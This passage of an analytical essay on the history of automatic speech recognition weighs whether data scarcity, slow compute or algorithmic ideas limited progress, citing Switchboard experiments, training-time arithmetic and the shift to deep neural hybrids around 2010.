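The deep hybrids did better than the older methods on recordings that laboratories already had, which indicates that a lack of transcribed speech was not the main problem. Seide and colleagues trained their network and their GMM on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls, most of which dated from the early 1990s.

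The Berkeley researchers of the 1990s were limited more by computing time than by the amount of speech they had. Ellis and Morgan's results showed that training a bigger network on half the speech could work better than training a smaller one on all of it. Hermansky (1997), in *Speculations on knowledge versus data in ASR*, already considered the supply of transcribed radio and television speech "almost unlimited" for most practical purposes, and thought HMM recognisers were reaching their limits.

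*Reaching over the gap* (Scharenborg, 2007) reports a general view that recent progress had come largely from more computing power and more speech data. Scharenborg expected that further data would not bring recognisers close to human accuracy, and that researchers would have to change their approach. Ten years later, Microsoft matched the accuracy of routine professional transcription after training on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech, roughly as much as IBM had used in 2004. Scharenborg was therefore right that the methods had to change, at least for this kind of speech.

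End-to-end training succeeded late because data was scarce. Baidu's CTC network needed thousands of hours of speech to compete with hybrid systems. A lack of data is still the main obstacle to speech recognition in most of the world's languages.

### Experiments that took weeks

Slow computers limit the number of ideas a laboratory can test. Berkeley's largest training run of 1998 took 21 days, so the same equipment could have completed at most 17 such runs a year. At the speed of a 2010 graphics card, each run would have taken about 14 hours, allowing more than 600 a year.

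The difference in training time matters most when several design choices interact. Four choices with three options each give 81 combinations. Testing them all would take more than four and a half years at 21 days per run, or about seven weeks at 14 hours per run. Researchers can save time by testing smaller networks or skipping unlikely combinations, but then they may miss a design that works only when several choices are right. This was a danger with deep networks, which needed suitable starting weights, many layers and thousands of outputs.

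If slow experiments were the main obstacle to better algorithms, progress should have sped up soon after training became faster. That happened with deep networks, which Microsoft, Google and IBM had all built by 2012. Harpy's history also fits this explanation, because its test runs needed less computation than Hearsay-II's and its developers could debug it more thoroughly.

A well-equipped laboratory in 2005 could probably have trained a deep network the size of Microsoft's seven-layer network of 2011 once or twice, but developing one through dozens of failed attempts would have been much harder. Morgan and colleagues' four networks of 2005 each had about 8 million weights and were trained on about 360 million slices of sound. One full pass for all four takes about 1.2 × 10^16 weight updates. Microsoft's network had 45 million weights and was trained on 309 hours of speech, which takes about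 5 × 10^15 updates per pass, less than half as many.

Slow experiments don't explain everything, because researchers could have tried context-dependent outputs on 1990s hardware. Faster computers would have made it easier to correct the belief that a network couldn't learn to distinguish so many states, but they weren't necessary.

### Methods that worked only at scale

Some methods might have failed when computing power was scarce, even if researchers had tried them, because they do worse than older methods on small machines. Examples are CTC, Whisper's multilingual training and Amazon's Transformers.

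The evidence from hybrid systems is mixed. The deep network's advantage over the GMM grew with the amount of telephone speech, but it was already clear in voice search with 24 hours of recordings. Morgan and colleagues' neural inputs helped about as much with little speech as with a lot:

| Training speech | Error without the neural inputs | Relative reduction from adding them |
|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 43.8% | 10.5% |
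| 64 hours | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| 200 hours | 30.8% | 7.1% |
| 2,000 hours | 20.3% | 9.9% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the standard recogniser also became more complex and the test recordings changed. Still, the gain does not appear to grow with scale. A laboratory with only 23 hours of speech could have discovered that the method worked.

Search algorithms are the strongest counterexample to the idea that better methods had to wait for scale. Harpy's developers, and later Nguyen and colleagues, found much more efficient search methods because they were trying to fit a recogniser onto a slow machine. These methods saved more computation with larger vocabularies, but they were already useful on the computers of the time.

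Error rates also understate progress in the slow decades, because researchers kept moving to harder tasks. The tests that Lippmann reviewed in 1997 had vocabularies from 10 to more than 65,000 words. On telephone conversations, the best error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004, with systems that mostly used Gaussian mixtures. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than two and a half times the improvement from Microsoft's first deep network on Switchboard. The recordings differed between the two years, and extra data and computing power contributed, but the older design clearly still had room for improvement.

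From 1988 to 2009, the computing power available for the same price grew between 16,000-fold and 2-million-fold, based on the doubling times that Huang and colleagues give. If better algorithms had simply followed computing power, they should have arrived steadily over those two decades. One possible reason for the sudden change around 2010 is that graphics cards made training 10 to 30 times faster with a single purchase. Ordinary processors would have needed about three to seven years to improve that much.

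### Little computing power and slow growth

Scarce computing power can mean that a field has little at a given moment or that its supply grows slowly. Only slow growth directly raises algorithms' share of progress, because the formula for that share uses the growth in compute, not the amount.

Suppose one laboratory starts with 1 unit of computing power and doubles it every year for ten years, while another starts with 1,000 units and doubles them only once. Both improve their algorithms 32-fold, which is five doublings. Counted in doublings, algorithms account for 5/(5 + 10), or 33%, of the first laboratory's progress and 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, of the second's. The second laboratory has the higher algorithmic share even though it started with far more computing power and both made the same algorithmic progress.

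This is why the share is 100% for Harpy's search but at most 25 to 37% for search in dictation, although both groups of researchers had slow computers.

Researchers also have a stronger reason to work on efficiency when computing power grows slowly. When it doubles every 12 to 18 months, making search 20 times more efficient saves about 4 to 6.5 years of waiting for better hardware. If it doubled only every five years, the same gain would save almost 22 years. A researcher with a slow computer can reasonably choose to wait when hardware is improving quickly. In the early 1990s, Dragon Systems both cut computation with rapid match and planned its continuous dictation product around the faster processors it expected within a few years.
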